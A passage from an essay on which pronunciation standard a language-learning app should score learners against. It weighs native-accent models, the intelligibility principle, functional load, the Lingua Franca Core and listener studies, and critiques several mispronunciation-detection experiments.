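The best-known defence of a common standard is older. In *Language varieties and standard language* (1989), a lecture he gave to language teachers in Japan in 1988, the British linguist Randolph Quirk argued that it was "dangerously mistaken" to treat learners' errors as evidence that new varieties of English were emerging. He objected most strongly where this led teachers to abandon Standard English as a model, which he said would deny learners access to international communication.

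As part of his argument, Quirk classified varieties of English in a way that separated ethnopolitical labels from linguistic ones. A label such as "Chinese English" could then refer to a group of people without referring to a settled way of speaking. Guo makes a similar complaint about the name. Guo also says Quirk warned that English could break up into mutually unintelligible varieties if local norms replaced the shared one.

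Quirk didn't think that Standard English was an accent, so this is not a defence of a native accent. In a newspaper article about English schools, *More than just talking proper* (1993), he wrote that people speak it in "an indefinitely wide range of accents". Of his four examples, John Smith, a Scot, and Bill Clinton pronounced the *r* at the end of "here", while John Major, a Londoner, and Paul Keating, an Australian, did not. On Quirk's account, the four shared mainly vocabulary and grammar.

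Quirk's argument therefore gives a coach no reason to prefer one of these four men's accents over the others. It may still support teaching the sound contrasts the accents share. All four men pronounced "leave" and "live" differently, and a learner who merges the two vowels loses a distinction that speakers of Standard English rely on in many countries. The argument does not support teaching the *r* in "here", since two of the four did not pronounce it.

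### A model to imitate and a measure of failure

Guo and Quirk both defend a standard as a model for learners to hear and imitate. Using distance from that model as a measure of failure needs a further argument. Children learn to write by copying printed letters, and most adults' handwriting ends up looking very different from them. Nobody thinks an adult with an odd-looking *g* has failed at writing, as long as other people can read it.

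The developer of a pronunciation coach can choose the accent that learners imitate separately from how the app scores them. An app could play "I think they want to leave here" in a General American voice, then correct a learner who says "live" for "leave" but accept "tink" for "think". Guo makes the same distinction for classrooms, where teachers can adopt a native model as a reference point, but it "need not define the endpoint of learning".

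The usual arguments for a native standard give much more support to the model than to the measure:

| Argument | Supports using the standard as a model? | Supports counting distance from it as failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries and recordings already describe it | Yes | No, they only make distance easy to compute |
| It gives consistent feedback | Yes | No, a score can be consistent and still reward the wrong thing |
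| Poorer students need access to it | Yes | No, and strict scoring may work against them |
| International communication needs a common standard | Yes, mainly for vocabulary and grammar | Only where a departure makes communication harder |
| The learner wants this accent | Yes | Yes, for that learner |
| An examiner or employer rewards it | Yes | Yes, as a forecast of the reward |

The equity argument is weakest when the coach scores learners by their distance from a native accent. Adults rarely acquire one, so the score would mostly favour people who started young or had good tutors, which are advantages that a freely available standard should help to offset. A student from a poor family benefits from hearing the prestigious accent and knowing how it works, but not from being scored every day on how far they fall short of it.

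Distance from a native accent is a fair measure when the accent itself is the goal. An actor preparing for an American role wants to know about every vowel that differs from the American one, and so does a customer who buys an American accent course. If an examiner takes marks off for a foreign accent, a coach for that exam should warn the learner to expect this, but the warning doesn't show that the examiner is right.

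### A standard that hardly anyone speaks at home

So far "native" and "standard" have meant the same accent, but in Modern Standard Arabic they differ. It is the language of formal education, the media and government across the Arab world, but Arabs grow up speaking regional dialects and typically learn the standard as a second language. *IQRA 2026* (El Kheir, Meghanani and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to build software that detects mispronunciations in Modern Standard Arabic.

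Each system received a recording and a reference text with the vowels written in, and had to output the phonemes the speaker produced. The organisers compared this output with the canonical pronunciation and with annotators' record of what the speaker said. The test set held 1,643 recordings, about two and a half hours of speech. Three experts in Arabic linguistics validated the annotations. For training, the organisers added 1,333 new recordings in which native Arabic speakers followed instructions to replace particular sounds with wrong ones.

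The organisers ranked the 19 teams by a measure called F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged sounds that were real errors, with recall, the share of real errors that the system flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The winning system had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.70, which gives an F1 of 0.72. The organisers' baseline scored 0.44. Around seven in ten of the baseline's corrections were false alarms, compared with about one in four of the winner's. The winner still missed 30% of the errors. Speakers had made the errors on purpose, and deliberate errors may be easier to hear than a real learner's.

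For Arabic, a canonical pronunciation is a reasonable thing to measure against, even though hardly anyone speaks it at home. Students of the Qur'an, one group that such software could serve, want to recite in the codified pronunciation, so a departure from it is a mistake by their own standard. El Kheir and colleagues also point out that replacing one of Arabic's "emphatic" consonants with its plain counterpart can turn a word into a different word. But someone from Cairo who phones home in Egyptian Arabic hasn't mispronounced anything. The standard has authority over recitation and formal speech because people use it for those purposes, and that authority doesn't depend on native speakers.

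Most of the practical arguments for a native standard accent are arguments for any codified standard. Dictionaries, consistent feedback and recognition by examiners don't require a native accent. An educated Indian or Nigerian accent could offer all three if publishers described it fully and exam boards accepted it. Guo is right that these are hard conditions to meet, since many local varieties have few reference works and their norms are hard to teach beyond small educated groups. Still, the obstacles are a lack of dictionaries and recognition, both of which can change.

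Even in Britain, most native speakers of English don't grow up speaking the standard variety. Sociolinguists cited by the linguist Laura Wright estimate that only about 12% to 15% of people there are native speakers of Standard English, all of them upper or middle class. The estimate is for the standard dialect, meaning its grammar and vocabulary, rather than an accent, but it means that most British children have to learn the standard at school.

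Codification doesn't settle every question, either. Egyptians commonly pronounce the letter *jim* as a hard *g* even in formal Arabic, while many other Arabs pronounce it like an English *j*. The designers of an Arabic coach still have to decide whether to accept both.

### Which native accent?

English poses that problem on a larger scale, because native speakers in Glasgow, Sydney, Dublin and Dallas have different accents. McArthur (2001), writing about English as a world language, asks whose Standard English learners should follow. He says the answer would have been easy in 1900: the King's or Queen's English, the usage of a small and socially confident British minority. A century later, that minority's accent was still an official pronunciation target for learners in many places.

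A defender could reply that the choice of accent hardly matters as long as everyone uses the same one, just as countries can drive on either the left or the right. This is a good reason for a beginner's course to stick to one model, since a learner who hears "fast" with a different vowel in each lesson may end up confused. But it doesn't justify marking people down for using another accent. Mixing accents doesn't cause the harm that mixing driving rules does, since Major and Clinton could talk to each other despite pronouncing the *r* in "here" differently.

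If a developer instead accepts every native accent, the coach must accept "tink" for "think", which is ordinary in Ireland. Anyone who still wants the coach to reject "tink" is relying on the prestige of particular native accents, and has to explain why that prestige should matter to the learner.

Sometimes there is a good reason to teach a particular native accent. A student may be preparing for an exam that uses a British model, moving to Toronto, or in love with the way Americans talk. These reasons favor different accents. ELSA's reported reason for choosing American English is that data for it is plentiful, which makes a product easier to build but doesn't give a nurse moving to Cork a reason to sound American.

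## The case for being understood easily

A nurse moving to Cork has no particular need for an American accent, but patients need to understand the nurse's instructions the first time. Many researchers think nearly every learner should aim for speech that listeners understand without much effort, keeping any traces of a first language that don't make it harder to understand.

### Levis's two principles

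In *Challenging Native-Speakerism*, Levis (2024) favours the intelligibility principle for pronunciation teaching, under which learners should aim to understand other people and be understood. Under the rival nativeness principle, they should aim for every feature of a prestigious native accent, and anything less counts as failure. Levis named both principles in 2005.

One of his reasons is that adults hardly ever learn to sound native. This fits the 17 training studies that Saito reviewed, in which teaching improved comprehensibility more than it made learners sound native. It is a reason not to require learners to sound native, but they could still use native speech as a model.

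Levis also argues that a native accent is neither necessary nor sufficient for being understood. Munro and Derwing's 1995 experiment supports the claim that it isn't necessary. To show that it isn't sufficient, Levis cites the linguist Jennifer Jenkins, who studied conversations between L2 speakers. Pronunciation caused about 67% of the communication breakdowns she found, but grammar and vocabulary regularly caused others, which a native accent would not have prevented.

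Levis's 2005 claim that there is "no clear correlation between accent and understanding" is too strong. When Munro and Derwing pooled their earlier data, stronger accents predicted more transcription errors. *L2 speech intelligibility* (Kang, Bae and Miao, 2025), a timeline of 50 studies, also mentions research suggesting that intelligibility usually falls as accents get stronger. These findings don't refute the intelligibility principle, which requires only the weaker claim that many features of an accent do little harm.

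The argument is most useful to a pronunciation coach for setting priorities. A learner may depart from General American in thirty ways and have ten minutes a day to practise. The nativeness principle gives no reason to fix one before another. A learner who wants to be understood can start with the few that cause misunderstandings, and may never need to work on the rest.

In a 2016 study, Levis and his colleagues had one native and one non-native teacher give the same pronunciation lessons to two classes. The classes improved equally and rated both teachers as excellent. Two teachers are far too few to show that a teacher's accent never matters, but the result gives app developers little reason to insist on native speakers for their model recordings.

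He also wants listeners to share the work, and cites an experiment in which native listeners adjusted to an unfamiliar accent after as little as a minute. A coach can't train the patients in Cork, but if people adjust that quickly, ratings of one short clip probably exaggerate how hard a speaker will be to understand over a whole conversation.

The Council of Europe moved in the same direction in 2018, when it revised the pronunciation scale of the CEFR. The 2001 scale mentioned foreign accents at the lower levels but stopped at B2, where it expected clear and natural pronunciation, so losing the accent looked like part of making progress. Under the revised scale, even speakers at C2, the highest level, may keep features of an accent from another language, provided that these don't affect how well they convey their meaning. The description of the lowest level used to refer to speech that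 native speakers could understand with some effort, and now refers instead to any conversation partner who is used to that group of learners.

Pronunciation researchers generally agree that understandable speech is a better goal than native-like speech, according to *Second language speech comprehensibility* (Crowther and Isbell, 2023). Putting this goal into practice has been harder. *Teaching for Intelligibility* (2026), a review of what became of Levis's proposal, still calls for more dialogue between researchers and teachers, longer studies and better use of technology.

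### How functional load ranks errors

A developer who accepts the intelligibility principle still has to decide which errors matter. The usual tool is functional load, a measure of how much a sound contrast helps listeners tell words apart.

Sewell (2021), in *Functional Load and the Teaching-Learning Relationship in L2 Pronunciation*, explains how linguists have measured functional load. The simplest method is to count minimal pairs, or pairs of words that differ in a single sound, such as "sheep" and "ship". Catford used this method to rank English contrasts in 1987. For a 1991 list, Brown also considered how common the words are and whether both belong to the same part of speech, as the verbs "leave" and "live" do. Part of speech matters because a listener can often rule out a noun where the sentence needs a verb.

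A broader approach comes from information theory. It asks how much information the language would lose if two phonemes became one:

functional load of *x* and *y* = (H − H merged) ÷ H

Here H is the average information that a word carries, in bits, and "H merged" is the same average after every *x* and *y* have become the same sound. Suppose a language has only four words, all equally common: "leave", "live", "think" and "here". Each word carries 2 bits. If the vowels of "leave" and "live" merge, those two words become identical and the average drops to 1.5 bits, so the contrast has a functional load of (2 − 1.5) ÷ 2, or 25%. If *th* and *t* merge, all four words stay distinct, so the load of that contrast is zero. In real English that load is above zero because of pairs such as "thank" and "tank".

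Researchers still mostly use the lists by Catford and Brown, which rank sound contrasts by functional load. According to Sewell, the two lists broadly agree, and both rank the contrast between the vowels of "leave" and "live" high. But both lists are more than thirty years old, neither author explained the procedure very clearly, and researchers still have no agreed way to measure functional load.

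### Do high-load errors do more harm?

Munro and Derwing (2006), in *The functional load principle in ESL pronunciation instruction*, tested the idea on consonants. Thirteen native English listeners judged 23 Cantonese-accented sentences containing different combinations of high-load and low-load errors. High-load errors had relatively large effects on both comprehensibility and accentedness, while low-load errors barely affected comprehensibility. Further errors in a sentence affected only its accentedness, and only if they were high-load. This casts doubt on whether a coach can predict how hard a sentence is to understand by adding up its errors, though 23 sentences may be too few to detect a cumulative effect.

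Sewell also reviews a 2019 study of Japanese learners in which only high-load consonant errors, such as *r* for *l*, lowered comprehensibility. Another study he covers, of speaking exams, found that high-load errors became rarer at higher levels, while low-load errors persisted even among proficient speakers. Perhaps learners gradually drop the errors that cause trouble. Examiners may also have given lower grades to people who made those errors, which would produce the same pattern.

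These studies leave open whether high-load errors make listeners miss words. O'Neal and Latham (2023), in *Does the Functional Load Principle Predict How Important Phonemic Contrasts Are*, tested this with non-native listeners. Chinese speakers recorded 24 sentences, most with planned errors, and 171 Japanese university students heard each sentence once and filled in the missing words. The students had more trouble with high-load errors, such as "lead" for "need", than with low-load errors, such as "wif" for "with". Additional high-load errors made the sentences even harder to understand, unlike in the Cantonese study.

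The test sentences probably exaggerate the difference. They contain 18 low-load errors, 12 of them in the word "the", pronounced "dee". A student could often fill in "the" from grammar. The high-load errors are in words such as "soup", "lawyer" and "library", which are much harder to guess. The experiment shows that some errors do far more harm than others, but it can't separate the effect of functional load from that of predictability.

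The evidence is weaker for the vowels of "leave" and "live". Munro and Derwing tested only consonants, as did O'Neal and Latham, and the 2019 study found no effect of vowel errors. Sewell points out that many speakers of English in Singapore and Hong Kong don't distinguish these two vowels, and that the contrast may not have existed in eighteenth-century English either. He warns against automatically giving priority to every high-load error. But this was the only vowel contrast Jenkins prioritized in her Lingua Franca Core, a list of pronunciation features that matter when L2 speakers talk to each other.

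### Weighting the two errors

A developer can build functional load into a score by multiplying each sound's penalty by a weight:

weighted penalty = weight of the contrast × GOP

Take the learner who says "I tink they want to live here". In the earlier example, both errors had a Goodness of Pronunciation score of 2.08, with higher scores being worse. Suppose the developer gives the vowel contrast a weight of 0.8 and the contrast between *th* and *t* a weight of 0.2:

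| Error | GOP | Weight | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "live" for "leave" | 2.08 | 0.8 | 1.66 |
| "tink" for "think" | 2.08 | 0.2 | 0.42 |

"Live" now gets four times the penalty of "tink". With a cutoff of 1.0, the coach rejects "live" and accepts "tink", which no single cutoff could do with the unweighted scores.

The weights in this example are invented, and only their order has some support. The high weight for the vowels follows the lists by Catford and Brown. The low weight for *th* and *t* is more of a guess, extrapolated from O'Neal and Latham, who classed *f* and *d* for *th* as low-load errors. This evidence doesn't show that one error is four times as harmful as the other. With weights of 0.6 and 0.5, the penalties would be 1.25 and 1.04, and the same cutoff would reject both. A developer could get better weights by measuring how often each error makes listeners write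 down the wrong word.

Even well-measured weights would apply to a contrast between sounds regardless of the sentence. If a learner says "live" for "leave", "Please live the room" would get the same heavy penalty as "I think they want to live here", although listeners would understand the first from context.

### Stress, rhythm and speaking rate

Minimal pairs capture differences in consonants and vowels, but listeners also rely on stress and timing. Kang and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by John Field in which native and non-native listeners understood less when the stress in a word was wrong. For example, someone who stresses the first syllable of "dessert" may seem to be saying "desert".

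Learners can stress the wrong word in a sentence even when every word has only one syllable. "I think *they* want to leave here", for example, suggests that somebody else wants to stay. Kang and colleagues also cite a 2004 study in which Laura Hahn found that correct sentence stress matters for intelligibility. In a study of only three native listeners, Beth Zielinski found that they relied heavily on the sounds in strong syllables and on the pattern of stress. If this is typical, a mispronounced vowel in "leave" will usually harm intelligibility more than one in "to", whatever the functional load of the contrast.

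Rhythm and intonation are harder to study in isolation. Jane Setter found that speakers of Hong Kong English differed in the relative length of their stressed, unstressed and reduced syllables, which can cause problems for listeners. Winters and O'Brien transferred the timing and intonation of non-native recordings to native ones, and vice versa. Non-native intonation reduced intelligibility more than non-native timing did. However, altering a recording can make it sound unnatural, and that alone can make it harder to understand.

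Across 37 listener studies, Saito found that comprehensibility was related to individual sounds, stress and intonation, and timing. Accentedness depended much more on consonants and vowels. Some of the research he cites links comprehensibility to speaking rate and to the number, length and position of pauses. A coach that scores only phonemes therefore measures mainly what makes speech sound foreign, and could give full marks to a learner who pauses after every second word.

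These priorities may differ in other languages. Crowther and Isbell point out that many languages have no word stress. *Linguistic correlates of comprehensibility in second language Japanese speech* (2017) found that, for learners of Japanese, errors in individual sounds seemed to matter little, while speaking rate and pitch accent (the pattern of high and low pitch in a word) mattered more.

### Understood by whom?

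The main objection to this target is that the same recording can be intelligible in one situation and not in another. Kang and colleagues describe a study in which listeners with more experience of L2 speech transcribed it more accurately, and a meaningful context also helped. A colleague who has worked with the nurse for a year may understand every word, while a new patient on a bad phone line misses half of them. Even "I think they want to live here" can be understood as intended if the next sentence is "They've already packed". An intelligibility score is therefore incomplete without details of the listener, the sentence and the conditions.

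Defenders can reply that the differences between listeners are often modest. In a 2006 study that Kang and colleagues summarise, the listeners' own first language had little influence on how well they understood L2 speech, and the speech itself mattered much more. In *Effects of listeners' dialectal variation on comprehensibility and accentedness judgements*, thirty untrained British and American listeners rated 29 Finnish learners of English. The two groups gave similar ratings overall and relied on the same features when judging comprehensibility, but they weighted features differently when judging accentedness. Being easy to understand was therefore a more consistent standard than being unaccented, at least between these two audiences.

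That answers only part of the objection, because British and American listeners are both native speakers, and an average over a panel can hide one group that struggles to understand. But a developer can publish who was on the panel and retest the coach with other listeners.

### When ease and understanding come apart

Levis's principle covers both intelligibility and comprehensibility, which can require different corrections. Crowther and Isbell note that two speakers can be equally intelligible even if one takes more effort to understand. In an interview with Zárate-Sández and Gonçalves (2024), Levis said, "I think we don't have a really good way to talk about intelligibility."

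Suppose two learners are trying to say "I think they want to leave here". One smoothly says "I think they want to live here", and the other says "I tink ... they want ... to leave ... here". The first will probably get the better comprehensibility rating, although only the second has conveyed the right message. The first learner needs to work on the vowel in "leave", while the second needs to work on pausing.

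"Tink" may also take some effort to understand. Sewell discusses research suggesting that a mispronounced word can briefly bring the wrong words to mind, especially for L2 listeners. A listener might think of "tinker" before settling on "think". If so, "tink" should score slightly lower on comprehensibility, even though it is just as intelligible.

In a reply reported by Crowther and Isbell, the applied linguist Ron Thomson proposes that teaching for comprehensibility would probably improve intelligibility too, because listeners usually understand easy speech correctly. This is plausible on average, but it doesn't help with "live", since listeners who don't notice the error may rate the sentence as very easy to understand. A coach trained on such ratings will learn to accept the wrong vowel. In a reading exercise, the coach can avoid this mistake by checking the vowel against the text. In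 free conversation, it may have to ask what the learner meant.

Comprehensibility ratings can also follow accentedness closely. Crowther and Isbell report correlations of 0.90 or higher between the two in research on learners of Korean. A developer who wanted a Korean coach to leave harmless accents alone would therefore do better to train it on listeners' transcriptions than on comprehensibility ratings.

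## The case for the listeners a learner will meet

An engineer in Seoul may speak English every day with colleagues from Korea, Turkey and Indonesia, and hardly ever with native speakers. About 80% of the world's English speakers are non-native, according to a figure that Zhao and colleagues cite. Some linguists therefore argue that learners should aim for pronunciation that suits the people they will talk to, even if few are native speakers. The intelligibility principle doesn't specify who has to understand the learner. On these linguists' view, a developer should decide this first, because the answer may change which sounds are worth correcting.

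### Local Englishes

The linguist Braj Kachru laid much of the groundwork for this view in 1985. As Guo explains, Kachru divided the English-speaking world into three circles. In Inner Circle countries such as Britain and the United States, English is a native language. In Outer Circle countries such as India and Singapore, it is a second language with an established place in government, education and public life. In Expanding Circle countries such as China and Korea, people mostly learn it as a foreign language.

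Kachru called Inner Circle varieties "norm-providing" and Outer Circle varieties "norm-developing". He called Expanding Circle varieties "norm-dependent" because learners there have usually imported their standards. His framework underlies the World Englishes defence of local varieties.

A Hindi speaker in Delhi might say "tink" for "think" and use English mainly with other Indians. A coach based on American English would mark "tink" as an error. A coach based on educated Indian English could accept it and still correct pronunciations that confuse listeners in Delhi.

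The circles are less helpful to the engineer in Seoul, who has no established Korean standard of English to aim at. Guo also reports criticism that the model is static, while people and accents move. A nurse who leaves Delhi for Cork takes an Outer Circle accent into an Inner Circle hospital. The linguist Barbara Seidlhofer kept Kachru's circles but distinguished national varieties from English as a lingua franca, which people use across all three circles.

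### The Lingua Franca Core

Jennifer Jenkins published the Lingua Franca Core in 2000 for speakers in the engineer's position. In *Global English and the teaching of pronunciation*, she says the Core does not cover conversations with native speakers.

Under the Core, learners need every English consonant except the two *th* sounds. They must not simplify a group of consonants at the start of a word, so "string" can't become "sting" or "tring". They must keep long and short vowels apart, as in "seat" and "sit", and put the main stress of a phrase on the right word. *An analysis of the Lingua Franca Core* (Fec, 2021) lists some finer requirements. Learners should release a puff of air after *p*, *t* and *k*, so that these don't sound like *b*, *d* and *g*. They should pronounce the *r* in words like "here", as most Americans do, but use a clear British *t* in "water". They should also get the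 vowel in "bird" right.

Learners can vary many other features. They can replace *th* with another sound, use the vowel qualities of their own region if they are consistent, and add a vowel inside a word such as "product". They can ignore word stress, English rhythm, pitch movement, and the weak vowels that native speakers use in words like "to" and "from". Jenkins thinks some of these native habits may even make a learner harder for other non-native speakers to understand.

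The Core therefore doesn't match either of the usual native models, as the example sentence shows:

| Pronunciation in "I think they want to leave here" | General American | Standard southern British | Lingua Franca Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tink" for "think" | Error | Error | Acceptable |
| "live" for "leave" | Error | Error | Error |
| "here" without its *r* | Error | Acceptable | Error |
| "to" pronounced like "two" | Sounds non-native | Sounds non-native | Acceptable |
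| Main stress on "they", with no contrast intended | Error | Error | Error |

The Core separates "tink" from "live" without numerical weights, but a developer couldn't simply load it into an existing scorer. The Core requires the vowels of "leave" and "live" to differ in length, but not necessarily in quality. A learner could meet that requirement by saying "leave" with the vowel of "live" held longer, and a model trained on American speech might still mark the vowel as wrong. The coach would need to measure duration and judge it against the learner's other vowels, because vowels get shorter when people talk faster and before sounds like the *t* in "sat".

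### What the Core rests on

Jenkins collected classroom and social conversations over three years from upper-intermediate to lower-advanced learners. In a 2009 paper, the linguist Osimk reports that Jenkins examined 40 communication breakdowns. Pronunciation caused 27 of them, the source of the 67% that Levis cites. Vocabulary, grammar, ambiguity and gaps in the listener's knowledge of the world accounted for the rest.

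Many of the speakers were Japanese or Swiss German. Deterding, a phonetician who reviewed Jenkins's book in 2001, mentions recordings of Japanese learners trying to describe a picture to Swiss-German classmates. Communication broke down once when a Japanese speaker's "red" came out as "let", and another time when "grey" came out as "gley".

The 27 breakdowns were real misunderstandings between people with something to tell each other, which are rare in laboratory experiments. But 27 is a very small number for ranking a dozen or so features of English. Counting breakdowns also doesn't show how risky an error is unless we know how often speakers made the same error and were understood.

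Intelligibility wasn't the only criterion for the Core, either. Jenkins left out *th* partly because it is rare in the world's languages and hard to teach, and Osimk explains that the Core includes the American-style *r* because it seemed easier to teach, not because it necessarily helps listeners. These reasons make sense for a teacher with thirty students and two hours a week, but they matter less for software, which can drill one learner on one sound for as long as the learner likes. A developer who treats the Core as a measure of intelligibility would be confusing what helps listeners with what is practical to teach in a classroom.

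### Do listeners understand their own accent better?

If a Korean speaker's English were much clearer to Koreans than to anyone else, a coach would need a different target for every pair of countries. Researchers call this possible advantage the interlanguage speech intelligibility benefit. *Segmental Accuracy and L2 Intelligibility*, presented at the 2023 International Congress of Phonetic Sciences, describes an earlier experiment in which Mandarin listeners were better than native English listeners at telling whether a Mandarin speaker had said "cub" or "cup". A Polish study found no such benefit for Polish listeners, and Spanish listeners did worse overall with the Polish speakers.

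The 2023 study tested Korean-accented English. Twenty high-school students in Seoul each recorded ten words, and 39 listeners heard all 200 recordings. After each one, they chose between two words, such as "bit" and "beat". Eight of the listeners were native English speakers, nine spoke Mandarin, nine Turkish, seven Indonesian and six Korean.

The Korean listeners showed no benefit. On words that tested consonants, they scored about 5.6 percentage points below the native listeners, although the theory predicts they would score higher. Six people are too few to rule out a small advantage, and the native listeners rated themselves as very familiar with Korean accents, which would also make an advantage harder to detect.

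The word "bit" seems to be an exception, but native listeners' low score on it probably reflects good hearing. They identified it correctly 37% of the time, compared with 53% for non-native listeners as a whole. According to the researchers' own coding, 70% of the speakers had missed the vowel of "bit", so a listener who heard the vowels accurately would often have chosen "beat". The non-native listeners' higher score may reflect guesswork, since guessing between two words gives 50%.

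Korean doesn't distinguish the vowels in "leave" and "live", so the engineer's Korean colleagues may have to rely on context even when the engineer gets the vowel right. If so, correcting "live" would help less in Seoul than in Cork, although Turkish or Indonesian colleagues might still benefit.

The listener groups mostly agreed about which speakers were easy to understand, with correlations between groups ranging from 0.44 to 0.89. Correlations with the Korean listeners were at the lower end, and on vowels the Koreans' results were almost uncorrelated with the other groups'. With six listeners and four vowel words, this could be noise or a real difference that an average across groups would hide.

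Other studies also found broad agreement. Osimk describes a 1982 experiment in which 89% of the participants found the same speaker, an Indian, the hardest to understand. Such agreement makes a developer's job easier, but it doesn't necessarily help a speaker in Delhi, whose accent those listeners may have heard less often.

A listening exam with varied accents could favour candidates who share an accent with the recording. Kang and Hirschi, in *Pronunciation Assessment Criteria and Intelligibility*, summarise two studies by Kang and colleagues. In a simulated TOEFL listening test, the accents made no significant difference to scores as long as the speakers were highly intelligible. In a simulated Duolingo test, 160 candidates from Indian, Spanish, Korean and Chinese backgrounds also had similar scores overall, but a shared accent sometimes helped. Indian candidates, for example, did better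 when they heard an Indian speaker.

Researchers who choose highly intelligible speakers exclude many pronunciations that some listeners might have understood better than others. The results suggest that people who are already clear can expect to be clear to most audiences, but provide little evidence about a learner who still confuses "leave" and "live".

The audience seems to matter more when listeners rate speech. Kang and Hirschi report that raters' backgrounds explain about 18% to 21% of the variation in their ratings. A coach trained on one group's ratings could therefore reproduce that group's reactions, even if other listeners would understand the learner just as well.

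### How quickly listeners adapt

Listeners also adapt to unfamiliar accents. *Beyond Native Norms* (Nijat, Wei and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2004 experiment in which Clarke and Garrett played Spanish-accented or Chinese-accented English to native listeners. The listeners processed it more slowly at first, but returned to near their usual speed after about a minute. Later experiments showed that this adjustment can carry over to new speakers with the same accent, especially if listeners have already heard several.

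Listeners adapt to a speaker partly by using words they recognise to work out how that person makes a sound. In the standard experiment, people hear a sound halfway between two consonants inside a word that makes sense with only one of them. They then start to hear similar sounds as that consonant in other words.

The same process could help with "tink". A patient in Cork who didn't already know that pronunciation could work out that this nurse's *t* sometimes stands for *th*. "Live" gives no such clue. The patient might learn about the nurse's vowels from "belive" for "believe", but would need to notice the pattern before the misunderstanding.

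Fast adaptation is a good reason to leave many harmless features alone, especially for people who work together for months. Adaptation helps less in a ten-second exchange at a bus stop. Clarke and Garrett measured native listeners' speed, so their result doesn't show that the engineer's colleagues would adapt as fast or that listeners stop confusing words.

### The *Beyond Native Norms* experiment

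Nijat and colleagues use this research to argue for what they call a target-population norm. They reason that because listeners adapt, the standard for scoring should come from the accented speech of the learners' own population and from what its listeners understand. They tried to support this with a detector of mispronounced phonemes that adapts similarly.

The detector receives a recording and the phonemes that a dictionary lists for the text. For each phoneme, it estimates the probability that the speaker mispronounced it. The researchers first trained it on 960 hours of audiobooks, read mostly by North Americans. To create errors, they randomly changed some of the expected phonemes, not the recordings, replacing vowels with vowels and consonants with consonants. If the reader said "leave" and the altered phonemes had the vowel of "live", the detector was supposed to flag the mismatch.

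They then adapted the detector to L2-ARCTIC, the collection of non-native speech whose annotators tagged departures from American English. They updated only the part of the network that represents the expected phonemes and froze the parts that process the sound, to change how the detector represents each phoneme without letting it adjust to new microphones or rooms. They trained one version on more artificial errors and another on the annotators' tags.

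The researchers tested every version on speakers who weren't in its training data, and calculated precision and recall by treating the annotators' tags as the real errors. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen tagged phoneme a higher error probability than a randomly chosen untagged one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Training | Recall at a precision of 0.5 | Precision at a recall of 0.5 | Area under the ROC curve |
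|---|---|---|---|
| Native audiobooks only | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Adapted with artificial errors | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Adapted with the annotators' tags | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

Adaptation clearly brought the detector's judgments closer to the annotators'. But the experiment doesn't support Nijat and colleagues' conclusion that people judge pronunciation by a standard that shifts toward the learner population, and that native-norm scoring should not be the default.

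The researchers object that native norms treat harmless differences as errors. A system with this fault should flag too much, but at a precision of 0.5, the native-trained detector missed 83% of the errors that the annotators had tagged. Nijat and colleagues themselves compare it to a tolerant listener.

The native-trained detector's tolerance depends on its cutoff, though. Suppose the test recordings contain 1,000 tagged errors. At the cutoff where its precision is 0.5, the detector finds 174 of them and raises 174 false alarms. At a cutoff where it finds 500, it raises about 1,160 false alarms. The same detector can be lenient or harsh, so its low recall mainly shows that it was bad at telling tagged sounds from untagged ones. Zhao and colleagues had a similar result in 2018 with a Goodness of Pronunciation system trained on native speech. At the cutoff where precision and recall were equal,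 both were 0.29, so the system missed most of the tagged errors and most of its corrections were false alarms.

A bigger problem is that the tags don't record whether anyone would misunderstand the speaker. A detector that matches the tags more often has become better at finding departures from American English, which is close to the opposite of learning a community norm. Nijat and colleagues partly concede this when they discuss how to build better databases, writing that labels in existing collections often rest on "an implicit native reference".

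Someone who gets used to Hindi-accented English finds it easier to accept "tink" as "think". Training on the annotators' tags may have the opposite effect on a detector, making it flag "tink" more often, because the tags treat *t* for *th* as an error.

Simpler explanations could account for some of the improvement. The researchers acknowledge that the detector may have learned which phonemes tend to be mispronounced. That could improve its results even if it were no better at recognizing what a speaker actually said. Zhao and colleagues had also chosen 100 of each speaker's roughly 150 annotated sentences from a common set, so the detector had probably been trained on many of the test sentences, though not on the test speakers. The version with artificial errors doesn't learn from the tags, but its gains were much smaller, and the researchers still measured them against those tags.

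L2-ARCTIC's speakers also come from several communities. They have six L1s, and the detector's results varied widely between the groups. At the cutoff that gave an overall precision of 0.5, 73% of its flags for Vietnamese speakers matched the annotators' tags, but only 36% of those for Hindi speakers did. Even by American standards, nearly two-thirds of the corrections to Hindi speakers would have been false alarms.

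The proposals for new databases are much better than the experiment. Nijat and colleagues recommend naming the intended listeners, recording their backgrounds, and asking them whether speech is understandable and acceptable instead of whether it matches a native model. They also suggest labels such as "clearly intelligible but accented". Researchers could then have patients in Cork and engineers in Seoul judge the same recordings, and train a separate model on each group's answers. If each model predicted its own group's answers better than the other group's, that would be good evidence that each had learned something about its listeners.

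### Objections to the Core, and replies

Critics of the Lingua Franca Core object most often to what it leaves out. The exemption for *th* looks safe with "tink" but is less safe with other words and substitutes. Fec describes a study in which Singaporean students couldn't understand recordings of English speakers who said "three" and "through" with an *f*. In another study, Japanese speakers began "theater" with a sound like *s* or *sh*, and fewer than half of the listeners in each group, native and non-native, recognised the word. Some wrote down words such as "shelter" and "shatter" instead.

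A defender can partly answer this, because Jenkins did recognise that *s* and *z* cause trouble in place of *th*. But this makes the rule harder to apply. In the 2001 review, Deterding asked which replacement learners should use, since *t* is common in Ireland and Singapore while many Europeans use *s*. A speaker who uses *t* might become harder to understand in parts of Europe. The best replacement for the patients in Cork could therefore differ from the best one for the engineer's international colleagues.

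Word stress is the other disputed omission from the Core. Deterding recalls being baffled by a talk that seemed to be about a seagull, when the speaker meant a cigar. He admits that this is an anecdote and that, as a native listener, he isn't the audience Jenkins had in mind. But Nakamura, who analysed the English of Japanese science students, also lists missing or misplaced word stress, along with consonant and vowel-length errors, among the errors that would seriously impede intelligibility. The Core does include making one word in a phrase the most prominent, and learners can't do that with "computer" unless they know which of its syllables is stressed. A coach can easily look up word stress in a dictionary, so the argument that it is hard to teach doesn't justify leaving it out of an app.

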